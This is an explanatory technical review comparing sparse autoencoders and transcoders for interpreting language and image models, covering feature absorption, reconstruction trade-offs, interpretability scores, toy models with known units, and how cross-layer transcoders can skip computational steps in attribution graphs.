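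But 200 is only a rough guide, because in Gemma the overlap stays low over a wide range of L0 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some features and too low for others. Chanin and colleagues earlier found that first-letter features in Gemma Scope were cleanest with an L0 between about 25 and 100. Attributions also become harder to read with 200 active features per token, so the cleanest features may not give the most usable explanations.

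### Matryoshka and orthogonal SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the training loss to discourage absorption. They require the first m₁ features to reconstruct the vector without the others, then the first m₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The reconstruction loss is

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m features. The early features have to be general because they must work alone.

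The δ calculation shows why this helps. Suppose "starts with L" is in the first group and "lion" is in a later one. On "lion", the first group reconstructs only (1 − δ)f₁, so absorption adds δ² to its squared error. If the penalty λ on activations applies once, the part of the average loss that depends on δ is p₁₁(δ² − λδ). This is smallest at δ = λ/2, so with λ = 0.1, δ would be 0.05 instead of 1.

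This protection works only if the two features are in different groups. The first group is also a very small SAE, so training pushes it to mix concepts. Because it has no "lion" feature, adding a little of f₂ to its "starts with L" feature would lower its error.

On artificial data, Bussmann and colleagues found that a Matryoshka SAE recovered general concepts that a standard SAE absorbed. They also studied a small model trained on children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "Lily". In one with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard SAEs and slightly worse reconstruction. Different training runs or sparsity levels can still give different features, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*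 (2025).

Orthogonal SAEs instead penalise overlap between features. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the squared dot products between decoder vectors to the loss. With complete absorption, d₁ and d₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so this penalty should discourage absorption. It would also penalise correct decoder vectors for concepts whose directions overlap in the model, such as the three at 120 degrees in the earlier example.

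*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises the overlap between one feature's encoder vector and another's decoder vector, to avoid learning several features for "dog". This version of the penalty may not help against absorption. In the proof above, e₁ · d₂ = δ − δ = 0 and e₂ · d₁ = 0, so the penalty is zero however much absorption there is.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared five kinds of SAE on a much larger artificial dataset, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies, and some concepts tend to occur together. The SAEs had only 4,096 features, because a real model probably also has more concepts than any SAE has features.

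Matryoshka SAEs matched the true concepts best, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. If precision and recall were equal at that score, a typical feature would miss 12 percent of the tokens with its concept. Linear probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.974, so the information was available in the vectors. The benchmark did not include orthogonal SAEs.

The best reconstruction came from Matching Pursuit SAEs, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) had proposed for hierarchical concepts. These SAEs select one feature at a time and subtract its contribution before selecting the next. Their features matched the true concepts poorly, and when the researchers made the concepts overlap more, the match got worse while reconstruction improved.

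These results probably overstate how well all five kinds would do on real models. Every concept in the data is a single direction, as SAEs assume, but some concepts in real models may not be.

### What a transcoder changes

A transcoder has a different training target but is also trained to be sparse, so absorption can lower its training loss too. Suppose an MLP layer responds to f₁ with the output g₁, to f₂ with g₂, and to both with g₁ + g₂. A transcoder with the same encoder vectors as before, and decoder vectors g₁ and g₂ + δg₁, predicts the output exactly for every δ, and the sum of its activations again falls as δ rises.

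An exception occurs when a distinction doesn't affect the layer's output. If the output depends on the first letter but not on the particular word, g₂ is zero, and a single "starts with L" feature predicts the output on every token. A separate "lion" feature wouldn't make the transcoder sparser. An SAE still has to represent "lion", because it reconstructs the whole vector, including parts the layer doesn't use. Training therefore puts less pressure on a transcoder to split concepts that have the same effect on the layer's output.

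Researchers have found absorption in transcoders, where it also distorts the connections between features. With complete absorption, the encoder vector of "starts with L" is f₁ − f₂. If an earlier feature writes f₂, its weight to "starts with L" is −1. A graph would then show "lion" suppressing "starts with L", although the model has no such connection.

Transcoders mostly share the other problems of sparse autoencoders. If a transcoder has too few active features, training likewise favors mixing concepts that occur together. Researchers also have to choose the dictionary size, and retraining can change the features, as in Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests.

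The clearer gain from transcoders is that they separate the steps of a computation, because each feature belongs to one MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder can lose some of this detail. In the "Texas" example, one feature in block 4 could write both the 2 units in that block and the 1 unit in block 6, so the graph would show the model's two steps as one.

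## Which reproduces the model better at equal sparsity

Neither tool fully reproduces an MLP layer's output. Several groups have compared how much each one misses when both have the same number of active features.

Researchers train a transcoder on an MLP layer and an SAE on that layer's output. Both have to produce the same vector, y = MLP(x), so their errors are directly comparable. To test the SAE, researchers run the layer, pass its output through the SAE, and let the model continue from the reconstruction. To test the transcoder, they skip the layer and use the transcoder's prediction instead. They usually repeat this at several sparsity levels and compare the two curves at equal L0.

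The results disagree. The skip transcoder in the third row is a transcoder with an extra linear term.

| Source | Model | Sparsity method | Measure | Better at equal L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Pythia 410M and 1.4B | ReLU, penalty on activations | Loss increase | Transcoder, or equal |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | Loss increase | SAE |
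| The paper that introduced skip transcoders | Pythia 160M | TopK | Loss increase | SAE over plain transcoder, skip transcoder over both |
| *DifFRACT* | FLUX.1, an image generator | ReLU, penalty on activations | Reconstruction error | Transcoder by a little, or equal |
| *Sparse Transformer* | Small model with sparse MLP layers | TopK | Reconstruction error | Transcoder |

### Opposite results on GPT-2 and Gemma 2

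Dunefsky and colleagues measured the loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. In all three models, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger ones. But they could run only one search for a good learning rate, so they ran it on transcoders and used the same rate for SAEs. They did try a separate range of sparsity penalties for each tool. They acknowledge that SAEs might have outperformed transcoders with other settings.

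Lieberum and colleagues found the reverse with the one set of transcoders they included in Gemma Scope. At a fixed L0, the transcoders increased the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP outputs did. Shi and colleagues note that this held across all six layers compared.

Both groups measured the loss increase at equal L0, so the choice of measure doesn't explain their disagreement. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that transcoders may work less well on larger models or on newer designs, such as Gemma's gated MLP layers. They also suggest that JumpReLU or other training details may help SAEs more than transcoders, or that one of the two groups may have a bug in its code. They add that Dunefsky and colleagues did nothing to prevent or revive dead features (those that never activate). Later SAE research usually takes such steps, so the two comparisons were made under quite different conditions.

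The training recipe seems the most likely explanation, because each group's recipe suited the tool that did better in its comparison. Lieberum and colleagues trained their transcoders almost the same way as their SAEs, with settings they had chosen by testing SAEs. They also gave SAEs a better starting point by initializing the encoder as a copy of the decoder, which makes sense because an SAE feature detects and writes roughly the same direction. They couldn't do this for transcoders, which read from one space and write to another.

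They also scaled the target vectors differently, dividing an SAE's target by its own typical size and a transcoder's by the size of the layer's input. The transcoder's target could therefore be much larger or smaller than the SAE's, so settings that work for one may not work for the other. Separating these explanations would require tuning both tools independently on the same layers, which neither group did.

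### The same training for both tools

*DifFRACT* comes closer to a controlled comparison. It studies FLUX.1 [schnell], which turns noise into an image in four steps. In the first part of the network, separate MLP layers process the words of the prompt and the patches of the image. The researchers chose both kinds of layer at three depths, giving six sites. At each site they trained three transcoders and three SAEs with the same architecture and training set-up, so that only the input differed. Transcoders matched or modestly outperformed SAEs at all six sites.

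Both tools also received the current step number, because the vectors change greatly as the image emerges. Without the step number, transcoders for the text layers had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

Identical settings can still suit one tool better than the other. The comparison also measures only how far each reconstruction is from the true output, not how it affects the image. In language models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that corrected neurons had a higher FVU than transcoders but changed the model's predictions less, so a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a smaller effect on predictions. A tie on reconstruction error in FLUX.1 therefore doesn't contradict a difference in loss in Gemma.

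### Why the contest is uneven

Leaving out biases, *Sparse Transformer* writes the two training losses as

L_SAE = ‖y − W_dec TopK(W_enc y)‖²

L_TC = ‖y − W_out TopK(W_in x)‖²

The SAE's input is the vector it has to reconstruct, while the transcoder gets only the layer's input x and has to learn how the layer maps x to its output y.

A gated neuron shows why this can be hard. Its activation is roughly a product of two numbers that both depend on x. If both equal t, the neuron writes t² units of its output vector, which is 1, 4 and 9 units for t = 1, 2 and 3. An SAE feature with the same direction can read these amounts from the output and reproduce them exactly. A transcoder feature reads t, and above its threshold its activation is linear in t. The line 4t − 3 is right for t = 1 and t = 3, but gives 5 instead of 4 for t = 2. The transcoder could fit the curve better with several features,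 but that would raise its L0. This may partly explain why transcoders did worse on Gemma 2 than on GPT-2, which has no gated layers.

Having the target as input isn't always an advantage, though. For example, a layer might have three neurons whose output vectors are 120 degrees apart, like the "French", "legal text" and "question" directions earlier. If the first neuron is active at 2 and the second at 1, the output is (1.5, 0.87). From this output, the simple SAE recovered only the first, at 1.5. But the layer's input may have perpendicular directions for whatever drives each neuron. A transcoder can then read off the 2 and the 1 and reproduce the output exactly.

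Something similar may have happened in *Sparse Transformer*, which trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active on a token. The layer's output has 256 dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors overlap heavily. Both tools had 8,192 features, 8 of them active, so the SAE's decoder could in principle have held exactly the neurons' output vectors. The SAE's normalised error was still 0.038, compared with 0.010 for the transcoder. The transcoder also matched the model's own neurons better.

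The paper's explanation is that an SAE can reach a low error with convenient but wrong features. That would explain why its features match the neurons less well, but not why its error is higher. Overlap could explain both, because the SAE has to infer which neurons were active from a vector that already mixes their contributions.

The result may not carry over to ordinary models, because this MLP layer is itself sparse and has the same form as a transcoder. The transcoder still did better when both tools had 4 or 16 active features, or used a different rule for choosing them, so an exact match in form wasn't necessary. But in an ordinary layer many more neurons contribute to each output, and a transcoder with a low L0 can't reproduce them one by one.

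If its encoder could compute anything, a transcoder could always match the best SAE. The input x fully determines the output y, so the encoder could calculate y and then choose the same features as the SAE. The comparison therefore tests how well a single linear step and a threshold can choose features from x rather than from y, and the result may differ between layers. A more powerful encoder might improve transcoders' scores, but each feature would no longer have a single encoder vector that shows what activates it, which is the main reason for using transcoders.

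### Adding a linear path

A plain transcoder is also inefficient at imitating anything linear that the layer does. To pass on a quantity a · x whether it is positive or negative, it needs two features, since

a · x = ReLU(a · x) − ReLU(−a · x)

One of the two is active on nearly every token. If the layer treats 100 directions this way, the transcoder may need about 100 active features before it can represent anything specific to the token.

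A skip transcoder handles this part with a matrix instead:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The researchers who introduced it in 2025 set W₂ and W_skip to zero at the start of training, and b₂ to the layer's average output. The skip transcoder therefore begins by giving the same answer for every input and learns the linear part and the features together. They compared it with SAEs and plain transcoders on the MLP layers of Pythia 160M, a small research model:

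| Substitute | Increase in the model's loss | Interpretability scores |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the MLP output | 1.10% | Lowest |
| Transcoder | 1.23% | Higher than the SAE's |
| Skip transcoder | 0.73% | Higher than the SAE's |

The plain transcoder's loss increase was about an eighth larger than the SAE's, while the skip transcoder's was a third smaller. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) concludes from this work that transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs and that the skip connection fixes this. On two models with gated layers, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained only SAEs and skip transcoders, so their experiments don't show whether plain transcoders do worse on Gemma 2.

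Comparing at equal L0 favors the skip transcoder, because L0 doesn't count W_skip. In Pythia 160M, W_skip is a 768 by 768 matrix that contributes to the output on every token. An SAE can't have the same kind of connection from its own input, because that input is also its target, and the identity matrix would reconstruct it perfectly without any features. A fairer test would also add a linear term in x, the layer's input, to the SAE's reconstruction, so that any remaining difference would be due to the features.

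The skip connection doesn't create an error node in an attribution graph. With normalisation fixed, the contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j through this path is

zᵢ (fⱼ · W_skip dᵢ)

which again has a weight that is the same on every input. But the graph loses some detail. Suppose a layer turns a "Dallas" direction into a "Texas" direction by a purely linear step. A graph with a skip transcoder could connect the "Dallas" feature straight to a later feature that reads "Texas", with no "Texas" feature at the layer that did the work.

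*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) tested skip connections on Google's newer Gemma 3 models. The connections lowered the FVU at a given L0 for both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. On a prompt about an acronym, they also reduced the number of feature nodes needed to account for a given share of the influence on the output. Some of that reduction is expected, because influence that travels through the skip connection bypasses the layer's features.

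McDougall and colleagues compare transcoders only with each other, but their release would allow a new comparison with SAEs. It contains both transcoders and SAEs on MLP outputs, with the same dictionary sizes and target L0 values, for every layer of five models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Which features are easier to interpret

Researchers usually measure interpretability with a language model. In *Sparse Transformer*, the language model reads texts that strongly activate a unit and writes a description. Using only that description, it then predicts which of 20 other texts activate the unit. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5. Lieberum and colleagues report a more demanding test for SAEs, in which the language model predicts how strongly a feature is active and researchers correlate its predictions with the true values.

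The advantage of transcoders over SAEs on Pythia 160M may not extend to other models. In Ye and colleagues' results on Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds of feature scored almost the same, and only the human rater found the transcoder features clearly easier to interpret.

The scores can also depend on how often features are active, since McDougall and colleagues found that rarer SAE features tend to be easier to interpret. Average frequency is L0 divided by the number of features, so it is the same for both tools at equal L0 and dictionary size. But if one tool has a few features that are active almost all the time, its other features must be rarer on average. A difference in scores could then reflect how activity is spread over the dictionary instead of how well the features match concepts.

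In the blind rating by Dunefsky and colleagues, the tools differed mainly in what their interpretable features responded to. Of the transcoder's 41 interpretable features, 6 seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, leaving 35 that depended on context. Of the SAE's 38, 16 seemed to respond to a single token, leaving 22.

The SAE used for this rating was trained on the MLP layer's input, so that both encoders received the same vectors. Such an SAE has to represent the current token's identity even if the layer doesn't use it, which might explain the larger number of single-token features. The loss curves come from different SAEs, trained on the layer's output.

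The paper on skip transcoders found similar results for SAEs and transcoders on feature absorption and sparse probing. Higher interpretability scores therefore don't mean that transcoder features have fewer gaps. If a "starts with L" feature never activates on "lion", its description can still be accurate for nearly all the test texts.

### What a tie means for attribution

If transcoders and SAEs increase the loss equally at equal L0, researchers can have a transcoder's fixed weights without more active features or worse predictions than with an SAE. Dunefsky and colleagues draw this conclusion from their results, and it is reasonable for a model's average behaviour.

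However, an attribution concerns one decision, and two substitutes with the same average loss can make different errors. One might increase the loss by 0.01 on every token, while another increases it by 1 on one token in a hundred and is perfect on the rest. The second gives a badly incomplete explanation if the decision falls on one of the bad tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues left a comparison of the two tools' errors to future work.

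If transcoders scored slightly worse than SAEs, that wouldn't settle which tool is better either. The SAE's score covers only how well it describes the layer's output. To trace a feature back through the layer, researchers must also use gradients that hold only near a single input, and neither L0 nor the loss measures any error this adds. A transcoder's score already includes the error from imitating the layer.

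The graphs in *DifFRACT* show that a transcoder can leave much unexplained even when it reconstructs as well as an SAE. For features of the image, transcoder features accounted for 46 percent of what the graph had to explain, and errors, including paths the search didn't follow, accounted for 30 percent. For features of the text, transcoder features accounted for 84 percent. The same kind of tool can therefore explain some features of a model fairly completely and others poorly.

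*DifFRACT* also tested whether its graphs are useful for changing what the model does. FLUX.1 tends to draw stop signs, ladybirds and similar things in red, even when the prompt asks for another colour. The researchers suppressed a feature for "red" together with three companions, and varied only how they chose the companions. Three of the rules use nothing but activations, so they would work equally well with an SAE. An annotator who didn't know the condition judged 240 images for each row:

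| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| "Red" only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| "Red" and the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| "Red" and the three most often active along with it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
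| "Red" and three from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's 5.4 percentage point lead over the next best rule isn't statistically significant. Its clearer benefit is that it destroyed fewer objects. It destroyed the object in roughly 33 images, including all 30 images of a blue strawberry, so it did almost no damage on the other seven prompts.

This is some evidence that attributions find causes that activations alone don't reveal. But every feature in the test came from a transcoder, and the attribution graph used gradients while the three rules that would also work with an SAE did not. Gradient-based attributions on an SAE, like those of Marks and colleagues, might have found equally good companions.

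## Whether a transcoder computes the way the model does

An attribution graph misdescribes the model if its transcoders reach the right outputs by different steps from the model's. This is hard to check in an ordinary language model because nobody knows the model's true units. Some researchers have therefore built models with known units, so that they can compare a transcoder's features with those units.

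### A language model with known units

The strongest evidence for transcoders comes from *Sparse Transformer*. Each MLP layer of its model computes

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK keeps the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons. Each neuron has a key, which is the row of V_in that determines when it is active, and a value, which is the column of V_out that it adds to the output. Every output is therefore a sum of 8 known vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation.

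These neurons are a useful reference only if they are also interpretable. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could predict with 86.6 percent accuracy which texts activate it, compared with 60.5 percent for neurons in an ordinary model with about the same loss. Small circuits also reproduced the model's predictions. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to restore 95 percent of the probability of "eat". Among the prompts that reached 95 percent, the median number of neurons needed was 12.

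To compare learned features with the neurons, the researchers take each true vector uᵢ, find the learned vector rⱼ most similar to it, and average over all N neurons:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ)

The name stands for mean-max cosine similarity. A perfect match scores 1. A dictionary of random vectors would score about 0.24 here rather than 0, because the measure takes the best match among 8,192 candidates in a space of only 256 dimensions.

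The researchers trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer with identical settings. The transcoder's decoder vectors matched the true values with a score of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the SAE. The researchers then varied the number of active features and the rule for choosing them. One rule, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations in a whole batch of tokens, so the number kept can differ between tokens. The table gives normalised errors and matching scores, averaged over three training runs.

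| Sparsity method for both tools | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Match with true values, transcoder | Match with true values, SAE | Match with true keys, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.564 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.493 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.593 |
| BatchTopK, 8 on average | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.564 |
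| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.422 |

The transcoder did better in every row. Its lead is much larger than the differences between training runs, so it is not due to chance. Matryoshka training gave the worst matches, although it had recovered concepts best in *SynthSAEBench*. Matryoshka training is designed for hierarchies, and many concepts in that benchmark belong to them, but these neurons may not.

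Even the transcoder's recovery is far from complete. A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. The transcoder would get the same average if it had found 62 percent of the neurons perfectly and the rest no better than chance. The keys score only 0.564, and they matter just as much for attribution because they show what activates a neuron.

This transcoder had the same form, width and sparsity as the layer it imitated, and its output error was only 1 percent, yet it failed to recover many of the layer's neurons. One possible reason is that the error depends mostly on neurons that are often active, while the matching score counts every neuron equally.

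The model is also small and was trained only on children's stories. Its neurons stand for things like loud noises or the moral of a story, and the researchers say it can't reason abstractly. Its sparse MLP layer also differs from those in ordinary models, which are dense. When the researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. Training transcoders on such dense layers would better test how they perform on ordinary models.

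### A feature for something the model doesn't have

Olah constructed a case in which a transcoder learns a feature that corresponds to nothing in the model. The model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most numbers in the training data are 0, and the others lie between −1 and 1. With this data, the transcoder learns almost exactly the model's own neurons.

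Olah then replaced 5 percent of the training inputs with copies of a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The model handles p like any other input, one number at a time, but the transcoder learned an extra feature for it:

contribution to y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On the input p, the dot product p·x is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and outputs p, which is correct. On an input with a single nonzero number, p·x is at most 1 and the feature stays off.

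Training favours this feature because it reduces the number of active features on p from three (one for each nonzero number) to one. The other three must stay off on p, and Olah found that their encoder vectors had rotated to keep them off. The feature appears only if an input recurs often and the training loss rewards sparsity. When Olah varied how often the input recurred and how strongly the loss rewarded sparsity, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two.

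The transcoder's output on p is correct, but its attributions are wrong. In the model, the first output depends only on the first input. In the transcoder, all three inputs contribute equally to the memorising feature, which produces all three outputs. If we raise the first input from 1 to 1.1, the model returns (1.1, 1, 1), while the feature produces (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

Language models memorise some texts, and a transcoder feature for one of those texts correctly reflects the model. But memorised texts often recur in training data, and if a text also recurs in the transcoder's data, the transcoder may learn a feature for it even if the model hasn't memorised it. Such a feature is therefore only weak evidence of memorisation.

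### Matching slopes as well as outputs

In Olah's example, the Jacobian reveals the difference between the model and the transcoder. For the three nonzero numbers in p, the model's Jacobian is

1 0 0
0 1 0
0 0 1

because each output responds only to its own input. The memorising feature's Jacobian has a 1 in all nine places. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.58, even though the outputs are identical.

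Olah therefore proposes adding the difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, which is 6 in the example. Computing full Jacobians for a real layer would take an enormous amount of computation, but we can estimate the sum by multiplying both Jacobians by a random vector v and taking the squared length of the difference, ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖². If each entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the estimate in the example is 12 in a quarter of cases and 4 in the rest, which averages to 6. Each product takes about as much computation as one pass through the layer.

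Adding this term removed the memorising feature from the toy transcoder, although the features for the three numbers in p remained slightly rotated.

A transcoder could also satisfy the new term without improving its mechanism. A feature that computes ReLU(100x − 99.9) has an activation of only 0.1 at x = 1, but a slope of 100. Features like this can correct the Jacobian while adding little to a penalty on the sum of activations. The tanh penalty is closer to a count of active features, so it gives them less of an advantage.

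A perfect match to the layer's Jacobian may not be desirable in a real model. If the model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian contains one strong response for the concept and nine weak ones that are side effects of the sharing. A transcoder that matched all ten responses would copy this interference. The low alignments that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured are therefore harder to interpret, but interference doesn't explain why transcoders scored below the same number of plain neurons in late layers.

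### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

The memorising feature is wrong about what happens inside one layer. A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out a layer's work entirely. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a model with hand-set weights that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each of the four inputs is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

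e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, neurons e and g each have an activation of 1, so i is 1 and the answer is true. If c equals d instead, only e is active and i is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

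The researchers trained a CLT and a set of ordinary transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed every output perfectly. The ordinary transcoders kept the two steps, since their second-layer encoder read only e, f, g and h, and its features were active only when the answer was true. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active features in the second layer, and eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of these each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the outputs of both layers.

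We can write such a feature by hand as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which equals 1 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other 15. Its decoder vectors can write e and g at the first layer and i at the second. In a graph, the answer then comes straight from the inputs and the XORs appear to play no part, even though i depends entirely on them in the model.

Training favours the shortcut because an already active CLT feature can write to another layer with very little added penalty. On a true input, the model's own neurons would count as three active features, while the lookup feature counts as one. A TopK rule doesn't penalise additional decoder vectors. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use does depend on the vectors' length, but it concatenates all of a feature's decoder vectors into one before measuring the length. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers therefore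 has a total length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features would have lengths that add up to 4. For strongly active features, the tanh function reduces the added penalty further.

The sparsity penalty counts only active features, so it may not discourage shallow substitutes, even though they would probably need many more features than deep ones. A large lookup table adds little to the penalty if few of its entries apply to any one input. The toy model has only 16 possible inputs, few enough for a lookup table. Real text is far more varied, so a lookup table may be impossible for many computations, and the CLT would then have to learn the intermediate steps.

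The same freedom is useful where several layers only strengthen one piece of information, the case CLTs were designed for. To tell such cases from skipped steps, the researchers suggest blocking what the first layer passes to the second. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only strengthens the information, and break if it computes something new from it.

### Signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

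Nobody has a ground truth for real language models, so the evidence for them is indirect. If CLTs move computation into early features, more of their active features should be in early layers. The researchers trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 of them active on average. The first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. Ordinary transcoders trained jointly on the same data had similar numbers of active features in every layer, so the vectors don't seem to cause the imbalance.

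Other CLTs may not share this pattern. Zhuo and colleagues trained one for Qwen3-8B-Base that chooses the most active features across all layers, and a middle layer received more than an equal share of them.

The researchers compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B from a publicly available CLT with graphs from the Gemma Scope transcoders. They used dozens of prompts, including memorised texts, sentences they wrote and sentences from the internet. For each layer, they added up its features' positive contributions to the predicted token. All layers contributed about equally in the transcoder graphs, but nearly all of the positive contributions in the CLT graphs came from the first two layers.

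Part of this difference would appear even if the CLT were faithful. A CLT feature is assigned to the layer it reads from, but its contribution includes everything it writes to later layers. If an early-layer feature for the current topic correctly writes to twenty layers, all of those writes count as an early contribution. Different groups also trained the two dictionaries with different methods. The result is consistent with skipped steps, but it could have other causes.

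A single prompt given to Gemma 2 2B shows more clearly what might be missing. The MIT licence, a standard text included with a lot of software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The model predicts "sell" with a probability of nearly 100 percent, and the two kinds of graph explain this prediction differently.

In the ordinary transcoder graph, a group of features that promotes forms of the word "sell" combines with a group that recognises lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Some connections specific to the licence also contribute. The graph suggests that the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and makes a small correction from memory. In the CLT graph, a "sell" feature connects mainly to features in the first two layers, which respond to individual tokens or are always active. According to this graph, the model just looks up the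 memorised text.

The researchers then tested whether the verb-list features do anything in Gemma itself. The features were active on 11 of 20 new texts containing such lists and on none of 20 control texts. When the researchers reversed the features moderately, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same change had a similar effect on a licence they had made up. They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph.

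This makes the ordinary transcoders' explanation more plausible, because the features affect the model on texts it can't have memorised. It doesn't prove that explanation, because changing a direction can affect a prediction even if the model didn't originally rely on that direction. The researchers acknowledge that the ordinary transcoders could have invented the intermediate step. This is also only one example, and it could reflect a gap in one CLT's dictionary rather than a general bias.

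CLTs don't always skip steps. The Dallas graph came from a CLT and still contained the intermediate "Texas" features, and changing them changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer as expected. But that graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues interpreted as a shortcut in the model. Training encourages a CLT to learn such a connection whether or not the model has one, so the shortcut is less certain than the two-step route.

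The researchers suggest measuring each decoder vector's length separately in the penalty, so that one feature writing to four layers is penalized as much as four features. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, this made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. However, a feature could still skip steps within that range.

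### Whether matching every layer is enough

Both kinds of transcoder have to reproduce the output of every layer, not just the model's final answer. Olah argues that this limits how far their steps can diverge from the model's. In the sorting analogy, two algorithms that also have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues hope for a similar benefit from their layer-by-layer targets.

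This argument fails for CLTs in the Boolean example. The CLT matched the output of both layers, but it computed the second layer's output from the original inputs instead of from the first layer's results. In the analogy, this is like reproducing the memory contents after every step by looking them all up from the unsorted list.

An ordinary transcoder can't write to a later layer, so the argument holds better for it, though not completely. The residual stream at the second layer still contains a, b, c and d, and the training loss doesn't force a transcoder to ignore them. The transcoder could have used the same four lookup features there, with no more features active on average. But one feature that reads e, f, g and h can replace those four, which may be why training found the correct solution. This advantage would matter less in a large dictionary with many spare features.

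Ameisen and colleagues measured the divergence in their 18-layer model. They made the same change to a vector in the original model and in the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, the lowest possible error is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error was in the effect's direction rather than its size.

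The differences grew considerably over further layers. The directions of the effects matched less well, by a similar amount for all dictionary sizes, though slightly more for larger ones. The sizes of the effects could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes diverge because the replacement model keeps the normalisation scales fixed, while the original model adjusts them after a change.

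Ordinary transcoders did about as well as CLTs on direction. Their normalised error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster over several layers. This test therefore doesn't show that CLTs are much less faithful overall, but it averages over many changes, and most of them may not involve a step that a CLT would tend to skip.

### Lookup tables and geometry

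Addition is less clear-cut. *The Circuits Research Landscape* describes research finding that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with operations similar to those of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task instead show features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. These features form a lookup table, which can give the right result for every pair it covers without showing that the model uses one rule for all of them.

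Olah separates two possible complaints about a transcoder. It may capture the wrong mechanism, or it may describe the right one in an unnecessarily complicated way. The second problem makes explanations harder to read but leaves them true. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey and colleagues call the lookup description accurate in some sense, but say it misses important structure and would need an astronomical number of features to cover everything a model computes.

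They propose replacing each MLP layer with a set of matrices, of which only a few are active on any token:

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) Uₜ Vₜ x

The function φ determines whether transform t is active, and UₜVₜ is the matrix it applies. A single transform can treat many inputs consistently, whereas a transcoder would need a feature for each. In a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, mixtures of these transforms had a much lower error than transcoders with the same number of active units and parameters. In the 18-layer model, the mixtures' Jacobians were closer to the original layer's than the transcoders' were.

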